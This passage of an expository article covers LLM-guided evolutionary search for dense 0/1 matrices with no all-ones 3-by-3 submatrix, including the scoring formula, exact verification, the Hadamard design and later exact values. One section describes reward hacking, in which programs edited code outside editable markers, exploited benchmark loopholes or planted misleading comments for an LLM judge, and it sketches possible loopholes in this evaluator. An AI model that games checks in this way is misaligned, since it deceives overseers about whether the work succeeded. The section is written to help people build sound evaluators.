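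But late improvements don't always need a stronger model. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from partway through runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only their numerical constants, using 24 evaluations per program. In 13 cases, this matched or beat the best score the full run eventually reached. Their tasks included placing circles and points, where small numerical changes matter more directly than in a table of zeros and ones. The Zarankiewicz search programs also contain constants, though, such as how many ones to remove and how often to try again, and the May paper does not test how much tuning them would help.

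The framework can also affect the results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a newer open-source system that outperformed both OpenEvolve and another framework on six of nine problems with matched budgets. Bhan and colleagues used only OpenEvolve, so a different framework might have found better matrices with the same models and number of calls.

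## How each program is scored and checked

The search ranks programs by a single number. Bhan and colleagues adapted their scoring formula from *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026), which used AlphaEvolve to search for graphs that improve bounds on Ramsey numbers. The May paper gives the formula in pseudocode, a simplified outline of the code.

### The scoring formula

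A program's total score is S_1 + S_2, where S_1 is the score of its first matrix and S_2 is the score of its second. At the end of a phase, the pseudocode returns the program with the highest total.

S_1 depends on the record, the most ones that the search has found so far in a valid matrix. If the first matrix is valid and has c_1 ones, S_1 is 4c_1 when c_1 beats the record, 2c_1 when it ties the record and c_1 when it falls short. If the matrix is invalid, S_1 is −1, however many ones it has. At 12 by 22, where the maximum is 132, this gives:

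| Ones in the first matrix | Record before the run | S_1 |
|---|---|---|
| 132, valid | 131 | 528 |
| 132, valid | 132 | 264 |
| 131, valid | 132 | 131 |
| 133, necessarily invalid | 132 | −1 |

The second matrix, which the team calls a prospect, may contain all-ones 3-by-3 submatrices. Each of these is a violation. The score compares the number of violations, v, with the number to expect in a random matrix with equally many ones. If the second matrix has c_2 ones, a randomly chosen cell holds a one with probability c_2/(mn). Treating the nine cells of a submatrix as independent, they all hold ones with the ninth power of that probability. The expected number of violations is therefore

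V = C(m,3) · C(n,3) · (c_2/(mn))^9,

and the score is

S_2 = ½ · max(0, 1 − v/V).

A 12 by 22 matrix has 220 × 1,540 = 338,800 3 by 3 submatrices. With 132 ones, half of its 264 cells are filled, so each submatrix has a 1/512 chance of being all ones, and V is about 662. A second matrix with 132 ones scores 0.5 if it has no violations, 0.25 if it has 331, and nothing if it has 662 or more. A program that sets a record of 132 and also returns a valid second matrix scores 528.5 in total.

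### The second matrix can only break ties

S_1 is always a whole number and S_2 is never more than one half, so the second matrix can affect the order of two programs only when their values of S_1 are equal. One program could then replace another in its cell of OpenEvolve's grid because its second matrix has relatively fewer violations.

The prospect has a clearer purpose in the Ramsey version, where the second graph earns a bonus only if it has more vertices than the first. This rewards attempts at graphs larger than the program can yet build correctly. The May paper's formula has no such condition, so a program can return the same valid matrix twice and get the full half point.

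Six of the seven printed programs earn the half point by returning some form of copy of the first matrix. Four return an exact copy, and the 11-by-21 program returns a copy with its rows and columns reordered. The 15-by-16 program tries to add ones to a copy while keeping it valid, which cannot succeed because the first matrix already has the maximum number. In the 8-by-23 program, a comment beside the copying step reads "Set G2 = G1 to try for symmetry/matching bonus". The formula has no such bonus, but a copy of a valid matrix earns the half point anyway. The seventh program, for 9 by 22, returns a second matrix made entirely of ones, which earns nothing.

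A second matrix with more ones would score lower than a copy. A 12 by 22 matrix with 133 ones exceeds the capacity for row triples by at least 15, so it has at least 15 violations. The expected number of violations at that density is about 708, so S_2 is at most about 0.489.

Programs that nearly succeed might be worth rewarding. Georgiev and colleagues found that continuous scores sometimes guide a search better than whole-number counts. When they looked for cylinders that all touch each other, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than counting the touching cylinders would have. The violation count could give the Zarankiewicz search a similar signal, but it would need more weight than the printed formula gives it.

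### What the pseudocode leaves unclear

The largest gap is that the pseudocode sets the record to 0 and never changes it. Taken literally, this means every valid matrix with at least one 1 beats the record and scores 4c_1, so the multipliers don't affect the ranking. The team probably did update the record, since the text refers to its current value and the stopping rule compares its values after different phases. The update would have to come after the scoring, or every new record would count only as a tie.

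Updating the record creates another problem if old scores are not recalculated. Suppose an early program sets a record with 40 ones and scores 160. Much later, when the record is 132, another program produces 131 ones and scores 131. The search would then favor the program with 40 ones as a parent. If both belonged in the same cell of the grid, the better program would not be added. This does not change which program a phase returns, because the first program to reach the highest number of ones always has the highest score. But the search could waste calls on poor parents. Nagda and colleagues avoid this by comparing every graph with the best published size, which stays fixed during the search, so a larger valid graph always has a higher S_1. Bhan and colleagues do not report whether they recalculated old scores.

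The pseudocode has smaller gaps too. It counts the ones in the second matrix only if the first is valid, but uses that number in either case. If the real code always counts them, a program with an invalid first matrix scores between −1 and −0.5, still below every program with a valid one. A second matrix with no ones makes V zero, so the formula divides by zero. The pseudocode also has no time limit and no rule for programs that crash. The score doesn't penalise random search, which the team discouraged, so they probably discouraged it in the prompts.

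### Checking every submatrix

A computer can check every submatrix of a matrix this size. The largest matrix in the search, 16 by 23, has 560 triples of rows and 1,771 triples of columns, giving 991,760 submatrices. The 11-by-21 matrix has 219,450. Saurabh checked three matrices in the same range, with between 277,134 and 456,960 submatrices each, and reports that each check takes less than a second on a laptop.

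An even shorter check is to count, for each triple of rows, the columns where all three have ones. A 12 by 22 matrix has only 220 triples of rows, and several of the printed programs test their own matrices this way.

These tests use only whole numbers and check every submatrix, so there is no rounding or sampling error. The result doesn't depend on how the program found the matrix or what the language model wrote about it.

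The program that found the 11-by-22 matrix shows why this matters. It builds the matrix from two circulant blocks, and according to one of its comments, the best choice found has seven ones per row in each block, for a total of 154. No valid matrix of this size can have that many. Row triples appear least often when the 154 ones are spread evenly, seven to each of the 22 columns, and even then they appear 22 × 35 = 770 times, more than twice the limit of 330.

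The false comment did not affect the result. The code tests each pair of blocks before accepting it, and the best pair that passes gives 121 ones. The evaluator also recounts the ones and checks for violations itself, so a matrix with 154 ones would have scored −1 even if the code's test had been wrong. The comment's only practical effect is that the program runs through all the remaining combinations, because it stops early only if it reaches 154 ones.

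A false comment cannot produce a false lower bound, but the evaluator does not remove it. This one stayed in the final program, so a language model asked to improve that program would have read it and could have been misled.

### How programs have exploited other evaluators

In similar systems, programs have earned high scores by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. This can happen by accident, because a random coding error that raises the score will survive selection just as a good idea would.

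The closest example is *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which also used OpenEvolve, in this case to search for programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. In two of four runs, the best program had lost a short piece of code that limited how much it kept. Each of these programs kept everything and scored 95.6, the same as a model with no compression. The evaluator had not checked the length of the output. The corrected programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 on the full test.

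In a longer run, the same error appeared in code the model was not supposed to edit. The best program after 1,073 iterations was genuine and scored about 90.7. By iteration 1,264, a program that again kept everything had scored higher. Poudel and colleagues traced this to OpenEvolve, whose default prompt did not mention the markers around the editable section and whose code did not enforce them.

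The Zarankiewicz programs use the same kind of markers, with the matrix size set outside them. If a model changed the size in an 11-by-21 search to 12 by 22, the program could return a valid matrix with 132 ones, 16 more than the maximum for the intended size. Checking the matrix's dimensions would reveal the change, but counting violations would not.

The evaluator must also check that every entry is 0 or 1. If it counted ones by adding up the entries but rejected only submatrices whose nine entries all equal 1, a matrix filled with twos would pass and score two for every cell. The pseudocode shows no check of the dimensions or the entries, although the real evaluator may have had both. The printed programs for 11 by 22 and 12 by 22 use neither loophole, since each starts with a grid of zeros of the correct size and sets entries only to 0 or 1.

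An exact check rules out several other kinds of exploit. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit evaluators that tested a condition only approximately. For example, a function required to be positive everywhere could be negative between the points the evaluator tested. This can't happen with a 0/1 matrix, because there are no points between its cells.

Evaluators that measure speed have had similar problems. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) describes kernels, small programs for graphics processors, that exploited loopholes to pass a benchmark's tests and appear 50 to 120 times faster. *EvoEngineer* (2025) re-evaluated kernels that the company Sakana AI had released after an evolutionary search affected by reward hacking. The reported speedup fell from 1.13 to 0.82, so the kernels were slower than the code they were meant to replace,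 and the number of successful tasks fell from 63 to 22. The results are not strictly comparable, because the original figures came from scripts that Sakana AI had not released. The Zarankiewicz score does not depend on speed, and the evaluator checks the whole output instead of a sample of test cases.

Other evaluators rely on a language model's judgement. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generated programming puzzles and used a second model to label the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that listed skills its code did not use, and the second model included those skills in its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code. In another case, an evolutionary search looked for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. It found prompts that caused the classifier scoring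 the answers to mark safe ones as unsafe. The false comment about 154 ones could have misled a language model if one had judged the Zarankiewicz programs by reading them.

One undetected exploit can damage the rest of a search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread its exploit through the population. In the system it describes, a second AI agent inspects each program's code and excludes exploits from the pool of parents. In the Zarankiewicz search, a false record would also keep valid programs from receiving the multipliers. If an exploit at 12 by 22 set the record at 140, a valid matrix with 132 ones would score 132 instead of 528. The search would also stop after phase three, because the count would appear to have reached the upper bound.

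The safest final step for a mathematical result is to take the matrix out of the search and check it with separate code, so that an exploit that changes the evaluator or the program's surroundings has no effect. Saurabh's scripts check the matrix's dimensions and entries, recount the ones, examine every 3-by-3 submatrix, and then compare the total with the bound to beat. Saurabh also used several checking programs that share no code, and Bhan and colleagues confirmed the matrices with their own verifier.

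## The three closed cases and the classical design behind them

The best matrices for all three closed cases come from one object, the 3-(12,6,2) Hadamard design. This is a family of 22 blocks, each containing six of 12 points, in which any three points lie together in exactly two blocks. Its incidence matrix, with a row for each point and a column for each block, has 132 ones. Deleting a row leaves 121 ones, and then deleting a column with five ones leaves 116.

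The program for 12 by 22 builds this design directly. The program for 11 by 22 finds most of it by enumeration, and the program for 11 by 21 reaches 116 ones by random repairs, without using the design.

### The 12-by-22 program

The program uses arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 10. The squares of the numbers from 1 to 10 leave only five different remainders, 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9, which are called the quadratic residues modulo 11. The program stores them as one set and the other six numbers, 0, 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10, as a second set.

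Counting from 0, the program fills the first 11 rows by shifting these sets. In row i, it adds i to each residue to find the positions of the ones in the left half of the matrix, and does the same with the other set for the right half. It then goes through the last row from left to right and places a one wherever this doesn't complete an all-ones 3-by-3 submatrix. The result is:

```
01011100010 10100011101
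00101110001 11010001110
10010111000 01101000111
01001011100 10110100011
00100101110 11011010001
00010010111 11101101000
10001001011 01110110100
11000100101 00111011010
11100010010 00011101101
01110001001 10001110110
10111000100 01000111011
11111111111 00000000000
```

In every row, the right half is the left half with zeros and ones swapped. Each row has 11 ones, which gives 132 in total.

The last row is correct only because the program puts the residues on the left. If the halves were swapped, the program would put a one in the first cell of the last row, in a column that already had six. A matrix with 132 ones must have exactly six in every column, and the program never removes a one, so it could not have reached 132. After filling the last row, the program goes through the whole matrix twice more to look for places to add ones, but there are none because 132 is the maximum.

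According to a comment in the code, any two rows share at most two columns in each half. This is true of the left half, but in the right half any two of the first 11 rows share three columns. The matrix is still valid, for a reason that involves three rows at a time.

### Why the matrix is valid

Any two of the first 11 rows share as many columns on the left as there are ways to write the difference between their row numbers as one residue minus another. For example, rows 0 and 1 differ by 1, which is both 4 − 3 and 5 − 4, so they share two columns.

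Every nonzero difference occurs exactly twice. There are 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs of different residues. Multiplying both members of a pair by a residue gives another pair of residues, so all five residues occur equally often as differences. Reversing a pair changes the sign of its difference, which swaps residues and nonresidues because −1 is not a residue modulo 11, so the nonresidues occur just as often. The 20 pairs are therefore spread evenly over the ten nonzero differences.

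Now take three of the first 11 rows. Let T be the number of left-hand columns where all three have ones, and U the number where all three have zeros. Each row has five ones on the left and each two rows share two columns, so counting the columns with at least one of these ones and subtracting from 11 gives

U = 11 − (5 + 5 + 5) + (2 + 2 + 2) − T = 2 − T.

The three rows all have ones on the right exactly where they all have zeros on the left, so they share T columns on the left and U on the right, and T + U = 2. For example, rows 0, 1 and 2 share one column in each half.

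The last row has ones throughout the left half and none in the right half. This row and any two others also have ones in common in exactly two columns. Any three rows therefore share two columns of ones, one fewer than an all-ones 3-by-3 submatrix requires.

The notation 3-(12,6,2) means that any three of the 12 points lie together in two blocks of six. The design is named after Hadamard matrices, which are square matrices of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. If the first row of a 12-row Hadamard matrix is all +1s, each of the other 11 rows has six +1s and six −1s. The columns are the design's points, and each of these 11 rows splits them into two blocks of six, which gives 22 blocks. Raymond Paley used quadratic residues to construct Hadamard matrices in 1933.

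### Deleting a row and a column

Deleting rows or columns cannot create an all-ones submatrix, so the other two matrices follow at once:

| Step | Size | Ones |
|---|---|---|
| The whole design | 12 by 22 | 22 × 6 = 132 |
| Delete any row, which has 11 ones | 11 by 22 | 121 |
| Delete a column that now has five ones | 11 by 21 | 116 |

One can delete the last row of the matrix printed above and then any column in the left half. All three totals equal the published upper bounds, so they are exact.

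For 11 by 22, the argument also works in reverse. The pair count in the upper-bound proofs shows that a matrix with 121 ones has eleven columns with five ones, and that every pair of rows has ones together in exactly two of these columns. If a twelfth row is added with ones in just those eleven columns, every triple of rows that includes it has ones together in exactly two columns, so the new 12-by-22 matrix is valid and has 132 ones.

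Every best 11-by-22 matrix is thus a best 12-by-22 matrix with one row missing, so the two cases are the same problem. By a standard result, only one 3-(12,6,2) design exists, up to renaming the points. Any method that reached 132 ones therefore had to find this design, and any that reached 121 had to find it with one row missing.

A matrix with 116 ones can leave up to ten of the 330 allowed appearances of row triples unused, so counting alone doesn't show that it must be part of the design. The matrix that the language models' program found is part of the design if exactly ten triples appear only once and those ten are the triples within some set of five rows, because adding a column with ones in those rows would then give a matrix with 121 ones. Bhan and colleagues do not report checking this.

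### The 11-by-22 program

This program assumes only that the matrix consists of two 11-by-11 blocks, each made by shifting one row. It does not contain the residues, but looks for the two sets of positions that give the most ones. It considers the 1,419 sets with five to eight elements, which form just over two million pairs.

The regular structure makes each pair quick to test. Shifting three rows by the same amount doesn't change how many columns they share, so the program can keep one row fixed and check the 45 ways to choose the other two, instead of all 165 triples.

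The program tries larger sets first, but none of these pairs can pass, since 12 or more elements would give at least 132 ones. The first pair to pass in the program's order is

{0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 7} and {0, 1, 2, 6, 9}.

The second set is a shifted copy of the residues: adding 8 to 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9 gives 9, 0, 1, 2 and 6. The first set is the complement of another shifted copy, the residues plus 5. The enumeration therefore found the same structure that the 12-by-22 program specifies in advance.

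It could not have found anything else, because the five-element set must produce each nonzero difference twice, and only 22 sets modulo 11 do this: the 11 shifts of the residues and the 11 shifts of the nonzero nonresidues. For each of these, the six-element set must be one of the 11 shifts of its complement. So 242 of the 213,444 pairs of sets with six and five elements work, or one in 882. An ordinary program can easily find one of them once someone has decided to look for two cyclic blocks.

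That decision was reasonable. Tan found that nearly all of the best small square matrices can be arranged symmetrically. Collins and colleagues had also used cyclic matrices, which they call classical, in their work on Ramsey numbers. One of their examples is a 15-by-15 matrix with no all-ones 3-by-3 submatrix, made by shifting the set {5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 11, 14} modulo 15. They then extended the idea from cyclic shifts to other groups.

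### The 11-by-21 program

The program for 11 by 21 has no such structure. It stores a matrix with 111 ones and repeatedly tries to improve it. Each attempt removes three to 11 ones at random, then goes through all the cells in random order and adds a one wherever the matrix stays valid.

The program then tries to improve the matrix by exchanging one 1 for two. It changes a 1 to a 0 and looks for two 0s that can both become 1s. If it finds no such pair, it restores the original 1 and tries the next. An exchange can add a 1 to the matrix even when none can be added directly. After trying every 1, the program fills any gaps and starts another round. It ends the attempt after a round with no exchanges or after 200 rounds.

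To save time, each test for adding a one checks only the triples that the new cell could affect. The random seeds are fixed, so every run makes the same random choices. Every attempt starts from the matrix with 111 ones instead of the best matrix found so far, so a single attempt has to gain all five ones.

The program stops as soon as it reaches 116 ones, the published upper bound. It isn't clear from the code where that number came from. The prompt may have included it, or an earlier program may already have reached 116.

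### All seven printed programs

Bhan and colleagues print the programs for the three closed cases and for the four cases where the search reached a known maximum. They group the seven programs by whether each one outputs a stored matrix, uses cyclic shifts, or repairs a starting matrix at random.

| Size | Group | Starting material | Final number of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 23 | Stored matrix | Complete matrix | 94 |
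| 15 by 16 | Stored matrix | Complete matrix | 123 |
| 11 by 22 | Cyclic shifts | None | 121 |
| 12 by 22 | Cyclic shifts | Two sets of positions | 132 |
| 9 by 22 | Random repair | Matrix with 97 ones | 100 |
| 11 by 21 | Random repair | Matrix with 111 ones | 116 |
| 16 by 16 | Random repair | Matrix with 119 ones | 128 |

The groups describe what the final programs do, which may differ from how the search found their matrices. The 16-by-16 program repairs its matrix at random, but it starts from a stored matrix that is almost cyclic. The first row of the stored matrix has ones in positions 0, 1, 4, 10, 11, 13 and 15. Shifting this row one place at a time gives 112 ones, and the stored matrix consists of these and seven more. An earlier program in that search probably built a cyclic matrix and then filled some gaps.

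The stored matrix for 15 by 16 also contains a classical object. The program treats the matrix as a table with 16 rows and 15 columns. Fifteen rows have eight ones each, and the last has three. Removing the last row leaves a valid 15-by-15 matrix with 120 ones, the maximum for that size. Tan lists only one matrix that achieves this maximum, up to reordering.

The rows and columns of that matrix can be labeled with the 15 nonzero strings of four bits. An entry is 1 if its row and column labels share a 1 in an odd number of positions. Any three rows then share 1s in exactly two columns, or in none if one row's label is the sum of the other two without carrying. Since the best matrix is unique up to the order of its rows and columns, the program's 15-by-15 part must match this one, however the language model arrived at it.

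The 9-by-22 program is a clearer example of repair. It removes between two and nine ones, refills the matrix and keeps the result if it has at least as many ones as before. The search is not exhaustive and never accepts a worse result, although a comment in the program describes it as an exhaustive search based on "SA". This presumably means simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts worse results to escape a dead end.

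Bhan and colleagues suggest that this remove-and-refill approach could become a general method for building dense matrices. Of the approaches in their programs, it depends least on the table's dimensions. The residue construction relies on 11 being a prime for which −1 is not a residue, and on its blocks fitting the table exactly.

### Whether the values were already in print

Bhan and colleagues write that they determined the three exact values "for the first time". None of the older tables of Zarankiewicz numbers states these values, which is consistent with the claim.

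*Zarankiewicz's problem k_3(n)*, an entry in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists values for square tables up to 16 by 16. It credits the early results to Wacław Sierpiński, Brzeziński and Čulík. Čulík found the 8 by 8 value in 1956. He also published a general theorem that year, but it applies to tables with 12 rows only if they have at least 440 columns. Roman's theorem gives exact values for narrower tables, but with the figures Tan computed for it, these start at 114 columns for 12 rows and 88 for 11 rows.

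Richard Guy compiled tables of Zarankiewicz numbers by hand in 1969. Tan rechecked them and found eight errors, all for 2-by-2 blocks. Since Tan still gives only upper bounds for the three sizes, Guy's tables probably did not cover them. The 2016 table by Collins and colleagues stops at 18 columns.

The matrix with 132 ones was used in this field almost 50 years before the May paper. Irving (1978), in *A Bipartite Ramsey Problem and the Zarankiewicz Numbers*, asked which table sizes force a one-coloured subtable of a given size when each cell gets one of two colours. Irving showed that a 12-by-22 table can be coloured without a one-coloured 3-by-3 subtable. The proof uses the 3-(12,6,2) design, which has 22 blocks of six on 12 points, with every three points lying in two blocks.

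Irving gives the cells of the design's matrix one colour and the remaining cells the other. Each colour covers 132 of the 264 cells, and neither contains a 3-by-3 block. Irving's first proposition connects such colourings with Zarankiewicz numbers. If half the cells are enough to force the block, then every two-colouring must contain it in one colour. Since the 12-by-22 colouring avoids the block, 132 ones are not enough to force it, which means Z(12,22,3,3) is at least 132.

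Roman had published the formula that gives the matching upper bound three years earlier. Tan also attributes to Guy's 1969 paper the argument that a valid matrix is optimal if its columns are evenly filled and use the full count of row triples. The literature therefore contained both the lower and upper bounds needed to prove Z(12,22,3,3) = 132 by 1978. Deleting a row from the matrix and applying Roman's formula again gives Z(11,22,3,3) = 121.

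Irving does not write down either value. The paper is mainly about colourings, and it cites an unpublished table of designs by Jean Doyen instead of printing the blocks. Someone compiling a table of Zarankiewicz numbers could easily have missed the connection, and neither Tan nor Bhan and colleagues cite the paper. Bhan and colleagues claim to have given the first explicit lower bound at 12 by 22. They were the first to state the number 132, but the matrix that gives it was not new.

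The 11 by 21 case was closed more recently. The lower bound still follows from the design, but Roman's formula gives an upper bound one higher. Davies and colleagues posted the matching upper bound of 116 in 2024 and published it in a journal in 2026. The deletion argument gives the same bound, starting from the 101 ones at 11 by 18, an entry already in the 2016 table. Of the three values, this one could most reasonably be called new in 2026, although it too was a short deduction from published work.

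Afrasyab calls the 12-by-22 value prior material but credits Bhan and colleagues with reporting it and cites no older source, so "prior" may only mean earlier than August 2026. Afrasyab's literature search for unreported values concerns other sizes. The paper also lists all 22 blocks of the design and uses the first 18 to 21 as matrices for narrower tables, so the design was useful for several sizes once someone had connected it with this problem.

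Judging by these tables and papers, the May paper appears to be the first to state the three equalities, though a paper on designs or codes might contain one of the values under another name. The 12-by-22 matrix was already known, and the best 11-by-22 matrix had to be a part of it.

### Recall or rediscovery

The language model may have learned this construction in training, since quadratic residues are a textbook way to construct designs. The 12-by-22 program gives some evidence of this, because it lists the five residues explicitly, labels them "QR mod 11" and doesn't search for alternatives.

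Other details suggest that the model did not remember the whole design. Someone who knew it would have filled the last row with 11 ones and 11 zeros without testing each cell. They would have had no reason to search a finished matrix for more ones, and would have known that two rows share three columns in the right half. The code looks as if the model started with a familiar component and then used some cautious trial and error.

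The program also sets a random seed but never generates any random numbers. The line is probably left over from an earlier version with a random search. If so, that version or a later one might have found the two sets by testing many candidates, as the 11-by-22 program does, and a model might then have recognised them and added the label. The final code doesn't show whether this happened or a model recalled the sets directly. It also doesn't show which of the three language models wrote the decisive lines.

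For 11 by 22, the program does the search, so the model only had to supply the idea of two cyclic blocks. The 11-by-21 program shows the least sign of recall, because its random repairs are a generic technique. But its starting matrix has no stated origin, and the last five ones may have been easier to find than the first 111.

The programs that Bhan and colleagues saved every ten iterations would show whether the residues appeared in a single step or after a series of partial successes. Another test would be to ask each model several times for a dense 12-by-22 matrix, without evolutionary search. If Claude Opus 4.6 produced the residue construction straight away, the model's memory would explain the result at that size, and the 300 or so iterations would have added little.

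## The other lower bounds and how close to optimal they were

Seven of the 51 cases had known maxima, so they serve as a test. The search reached the maximum in four (8 by 23, 9 by 22, 15 by 16 and 16 by 16) and fell short in the other three.

If the search did equally well on the 44 open cases, it found the maximum in about 25 of them. Three of those are the closed cases, leaving about 22 of the other 41. But seven cases are too few for a firm estimate, since four successes in seven give a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 90% for the true rate. Many of the open cases are also larger, with up to 368 cells, compared with 184 to 256 in the four tables where the search succeeded.

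The successes at 15 by 16 and 16 by 16 were harder to achieve than they look because, according to the 2016 table by Collins and colleagues, each of these sizes has only one best matrix, up to reordering.

Bhan and colleagues suggest that many of their 41 bounds may be optimal. The control test makes this plausible but cannot show which ones are.

### The May bounds against later exact values

The May paper prints its results as a grid, with the search's lower bound and a published upper bound for each size. In August 2026, two papers settled several of these sizes: Afrasyab's, and one by Hou (2026), in *Seven Exact Finite Zarankiewicz Numbers from a Single 13 × 18 Core*. Between them they give both the May bound and the exact value for eight of the 41 cases:

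| Size | May lower bound | Exact value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 by 18 | 108 | 108 | 0 |
| 13 by 17 | 106 | 110 | 4 |
| 13 by 18 | 115 | 116 | 1 |
| 13 by 22 | 137 | 137 | 0 |
| 14 by 17 | 118 | 118 | 0 |
| 14 by 18 | 124 | 124 | 0 |
| 15 by 17 | 125 | 126 | 1 |
| 15 by 18 | 132 | 132 | 0 |

Five of the eight May bounds were exact, close to the rate in the control test. But at least eight of the 41 were too low, including the three in this table. Saurabh raised the other five, three by local search and two by adding a column of zeros to matrices found that way.

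Neither group is a fair sample. A case is easier to settle when its lower bound is already close to a good upper bound, so the settled cases tend to be ones where the May search did well. Saurabh's search system looked for sizes where the May bound was visibly weak.

Afrasyab also found the exact values at 12 by 19, 12 by 20 and 12 by 21, which are 114, 120 and 126. Each column of the May paper's 12-by-22 matrix has six ones, so deleting columns from it gives matrices that reach all three values. With these, at least 14 of the 44 open cases now have exact values.

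The size of the table does not explain the shortfalls. The search started from scratch at each size, and it fell four short of the maximum at 13 by 17 but reached the maximum at 14 by 17.

### Closed cases that nobody noticed

At 14 by 17, 14 by 18 and 15 by 18, the May lower bounds equal upper bounds that Collins and colleagues published in 2016, so the May paper settled these cases. Bhan and colleagues did not mark them as exact because, as Hou points out, they compared their results with looser upper bounds.

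Some of those bounds came from Tan's table, which lists Roman's bound wherever Tan had not proved an exact value, because it appeared at least as tight as the other general bounds in the literature. The 2016 table also carries improvements from one size to the next, and for nearly square tables this makes a large difference:

| Size | Roman's bound | 2016 table |
|---|---|---|
| 14 by 17 | 125 | 118 |
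| 14 by 18 | 130 | 124 |
| 15 by 18 | 139 | 132 |
| 16 by 18 | 148 | 140 |

The linear program of Davies and colleagues is too weak to close these gaps. At 16 by 18 it gives 146, the figure in the May grid.

The 15-by-18 matrix is enough to settle five cases, because it and four smaller matrices obtained from it match the upper bounds in the 2016 table. It has 132 ones in 15 rows, so some row has at most eight, and deleting that row leaves at least 124 ones at 14 by 18. The resulting matrix also has a row with at most eight ones, and deleting it leaves at least 116 at 13 by 18. Each of these two smaller matrices has a column with at most six ones. Deleting that column leaves at least 118 ones at 14 by 17 and at least 110 at 13 by 17.

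The May paper could therefore have reported eight exact values instead of three without further search. For two of the eight, at 13 by 17 and 13 by 18, its grid shows lower figures of 106 and 115.

### Bounds that other May matrices improve

The same comparison between sizes improves the May bounds at all five of Saurabh's sizes. One can add rows or columns to a smaller matrix as well as delete them from a larger one. A new column with two ones can't be part of an all-ones 3-by-3 submatrix, which needs three ones in each column. Each extra column therefore allows at least two more ones, and so does each extra row.

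The May grid lists a lower bound of 121 for 14 by 19, but adding a column with two ones to the May paper's 14-by-18 matrix gives 126. For 13 by 19, the grid lists 114, but deleting the three columns with the fewest ones from the 13-by-22 matrix removes at most 18 of its 137 ones, leaving at least 119.

Upper bounds improve too, because the deletion argument extends the 2016 table to sizes beyond its last column:

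| Size | May lower bound | Lower bound from other May matrices | Upper bound in the May grid | Upper bound from the 2016 table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 by 19 | 114 | 119 | 125 | 122 |
| 14 by 19 | 121 | 126 | 135 | 130 |
| 14 by 20 | 125 | 128 | 140 | 136 |
| 16 by 18 | 130 | 134 | 146 | 140 |
| 16 by 19 | 132 | 136 | 152 | 147 |

The May bounds at these sizes are between 3 and 15 ones too low. Saurabh's new bound exceeds the figure that follows from the May matrices only at 16 by 18, where the new bound is 136.

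This method can raise all of the eight May bounds known to be too low except the one for 15 by 17. Deleting the emptiest column from a 15-by-18 matrix with 132 ones guarantees only 125 ones, because that column might have seven. Reaching 126 requires a matrix with a column of six.

### Hou's 13-by-18 core

Hou's matrices have such columns. Six of the seven exact values come from one 13-by-18 matrix with 116 ones, which Hou calls the core.

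To extend it, Hou tested all 43,758 possible rows with eight ones. Exactly two can be added without creating an all-ones 3-by-3 submatrix. Adding either one gives a 14-by-18 matrix with 124 ones, which equals the published upper bound, so a row with nine ones could not have worked. Both rows can also be added together, giving a 15-by-18 matrix with 132 ones.

At each of these three sizes, the matrix has a column with six ones. Deleting it gives the best matrix for the table with 17 columns:

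| Rows | Ones in 18 columns | Ones in 17 columns |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 116 | 110 |
| 14 | 124 | 118 |
| 15 | 132 | 126 |

The upper bounds for all six are in the 2016 table, so the matrices complete the proofs. Hou does not claim that the core is the only 13-by-18 matrix with 116 ones. Another such matrix might allow different extensions.

Rowshan and Gholami had already stated the value at 13 by 17 as an equality in a 2021 preprint. The tables they cited gave only an upper bound, however, and the 2022 journal version changed the statement to an inequality. Hou contributes a matrix of this size that reaches the bound.

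Hou's seventh value, 108 at 12 by 18, needed a new upper bound. The May search had already found a matrix with 108 ones, but the upper bound in the 2016 table was 109. Hou ruled out 109 by using the fact that a valid 12-by-17 matrix has at most 103 ones, and that only one matrix, up to reordering, reaches 103.

Suppose a valid 12-by-18 matrix had 109 ones. Every column would have at least six, because deleting a column with five or fewer would leave at least 104 ones in 17 columns, where the maximum is 103. Seventeen columns would therefore have six ones and one would have seven. Deleting a column of six would leave 103 ones, so the remaining columns would form the unique 12-by-17 matrix with that many. Any matrix with 109 ones would thus be that matrix plus a column with six ones. There are 924 ways to place six ones in 12 rows, and Hou's program found that each creates an all-ones 3-by-3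 submatrix.

Afrasyab proved the same upper bound without using the uniqueness result. The proof splits the problem into four cases and rules out each with a branching search, giving an exact certificate at the end of every branch. For 13 by 18, Afrasyab also built a long certificate proof that 117 ones are impossible, although this follows from the upper bound of 110 for 13 by 17 by deleting one column.

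### Why a 13-by-22 matrix cannot have 138 ones

The 13-by-22 case is outside the 2016 table and has no such shortcut. Afrasyab had to rule out 138 ones directly to show that the May paper's 137 is the maximum.

The proof starts by counting row triples, which gives a matrix with 13 rows a capacity of 2 × 286 = 572. Placing 138 ones uses at least 530 of that capacity, a minimum reached with sixteen columns of six ones and six columns of seven. This is 42 below the limit, so the count alone does not rule out 138.

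It does limit how uneven the columns can be. Compared with the straight line through the costs of columns with six and seven ones, a column with d ones uses an extra

p(d) = C(d,3) − 15d + 70.

A column's extra is 0 if it has six or seven ones, 5 if it has five, 6 if it has eight, 14 if it has four and 19 if it has nine. The extras over all 22 columns can total at most 42. Afrasyab's program listed all 83 combinations of column sizes, called profiles, that satisfy this limit and add up to 138 ones.

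Linear programming excludes 77 of the profiles. For a given profile, the program has a variable for each possible column (a set of rows of a permitted size), which counts how often the matrix uses that column. The constraints fix the number of columns of each size and let each triple of rows appear together in at most two columns. The program also fixes one column in advance, which loses no generality because the rows can be reordered. Since the variables may take fractional values, the program allows more than actual matrices do, so if it has no solution, no matrix with that profile exists.

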